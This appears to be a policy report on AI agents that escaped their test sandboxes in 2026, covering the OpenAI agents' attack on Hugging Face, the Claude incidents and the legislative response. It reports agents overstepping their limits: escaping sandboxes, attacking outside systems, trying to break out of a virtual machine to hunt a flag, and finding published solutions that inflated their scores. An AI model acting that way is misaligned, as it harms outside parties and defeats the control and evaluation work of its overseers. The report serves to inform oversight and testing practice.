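Open internet access does not always make an evaluation's estimate more accurate. On Cybench, some models with internet access found published solutions, which made their scores less informative. OpenAI's agents did not raise their scores by breaking into Hugging Face. Evaluators can learn a great deal about an agent from its skill at deceiving a stranger on GitHub, but little about whether it can break into a particular simulated network.

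Evaluators can keep some of the realism by putting common tools and documentation inside the sandbox before the test. An agent may still need a tool that nobody anticipated, so evaluators could report its score as a lower bound on its ability. Simulated websites can replace the rest of the internet, but newer models often recognise them as simulated. Anthropic accepts that some evaluations may need real internet access. For its own pre-release models, it will work with the outside evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope.

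Some security practitioners told Axios in August that agents leaving their test environments was nothing new, and that they were surprised the AI companies had lacked the controls to see it happen (*AI agents have a history of escaping tests*). Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, accused the AI companies of "fear-mongering" and said that his team had similar breakouts in 2019. A prototype on his co-founder's home network logged in to a device using the device's default password. A badly configured firewall then let the prototype leave the home network and start scanning other systems.

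Evan Peña, a co-founder of the security start-up Armadin, described an agent that tried to break out of the virtual machine hosting a capture-the-flag exercise to look for the flag on the system behind it. His team had to add guardrails and rules of engagement, and teach the agent not to look for flags all the time, since a real customer's network contains databases instead. Peña and Antani both recommend treating agents like possible insider threats, by limiting their permissions and logging everything they do.

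Their companies sell security products, and these are recollections without published records. But Antani's story resembles the Claude incidents, because in both an agent used an open connection. It supports the view, which Anthropic shares, that proper isolation would have prevented the Claude incidents.

The practitioners' argument applies less well to OpenAI's agents, which escaped from a tested sandbox through unknown flaws that no checklist could reliably have caught. Better monitoring might still have ended the July attack before it reached Hugging Face. The practitioners are right that much of the harm was avoidable, but that does not make the escape itself ordinary.

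Others suspected that OpenAI's disclosure was a marketing exercise. Hutchins called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". The publicity may have suited OpenAI, but Hugging Face had disclosed the attack five days earlier without knowing who was responsible, so OpenAI did not invent the incident.

### Pauses, audits and outside scrutiny

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training tasks for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review when it published its August post. Irregular cut off internet access for the models it tests. AISI is auditing its past evaluations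 for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

Most of what outsiders know about these changes comes from the organisations that made them. In his letter, Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, who was responsible for reviewing the logs, and how often its models had acted outside their authorised environments over the previous year. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and for $100 million in computing resources to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

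### The Senate hearing and the AI Kill Switch Act

On 30 September a subcommittee of the Senate's homeland security committee held a hearing called "Rogue AI". Its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, had already sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Hawley said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify.

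Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Hawley wants product-liability standards for AI developers. According to Liu, he said at the hearing, "If you break it, you pay for it." Andy Kim, the subcommittee's leading Democrat, worried that many incidents may never become public. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development, stronger monitoring, and keeping models' reasoning readable.

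Senators disagreed about whether stricter rules would help China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, argued that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents operate freely.

Congress already had a bill that cited the Hugging Face attack. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that cost more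 than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers a system to others, the bill covers it only if the operator also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

The bill would probably not have applied to the attack that its sponsors cited. It covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and Tom's Hardware concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power. It also covers only systems that a company offers to others, while an unreleased model carried out most of the attack. The draft is dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything, which may explain why it does not fit the attack.

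Some exemption for tests makes sense, because evaluators deliberately provoke bad behaviour and would otherwise have to report their ordinary work. But the exemption could end when an agent affects a system outside the test, which would leave simulated attacks exempt. The bill would then cover every intrusion described here if it also included internal models and lowered its threshold for harm. It now requires reports only for a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss-of-control scenario.

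A shutdown power would also have added little, because the evaluators could mostly stop their agents already. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of noticing the attack, and OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time. The evaluators didn't know that an attack was under way, or had no staff who understood how serious it was.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. He will have more influence by then, because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus and will control the chamber.

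The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, may fit these incidents better. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model, with no exception for tests (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A separate item on models that deceive their developers does exempt tests. As introduced, the bill would also stop states from adding certain new obligations. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan has since proposed keeping state laws that offer stronger protection, which is closer to Lieu's position.

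### Moves towards shared rules

Anthropic has asked every outside organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to its August rules. These overlap heavily with AISI's changes. Both restrict internet access by default and require live monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved. Any evaluator that works for several developers has a practical reason to follow the strictest set of rules for all its clients.

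On 4 September, state lawmakers Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on the leading developers to agree on an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). Anthropic has separately called for an externally verifiable way to coordinate the pace of AI development. A pact on testing would be a smaller step and easier to verify, because an auditor can check whether a sandbox has an internet connection without judging how fast a whole industry should move.
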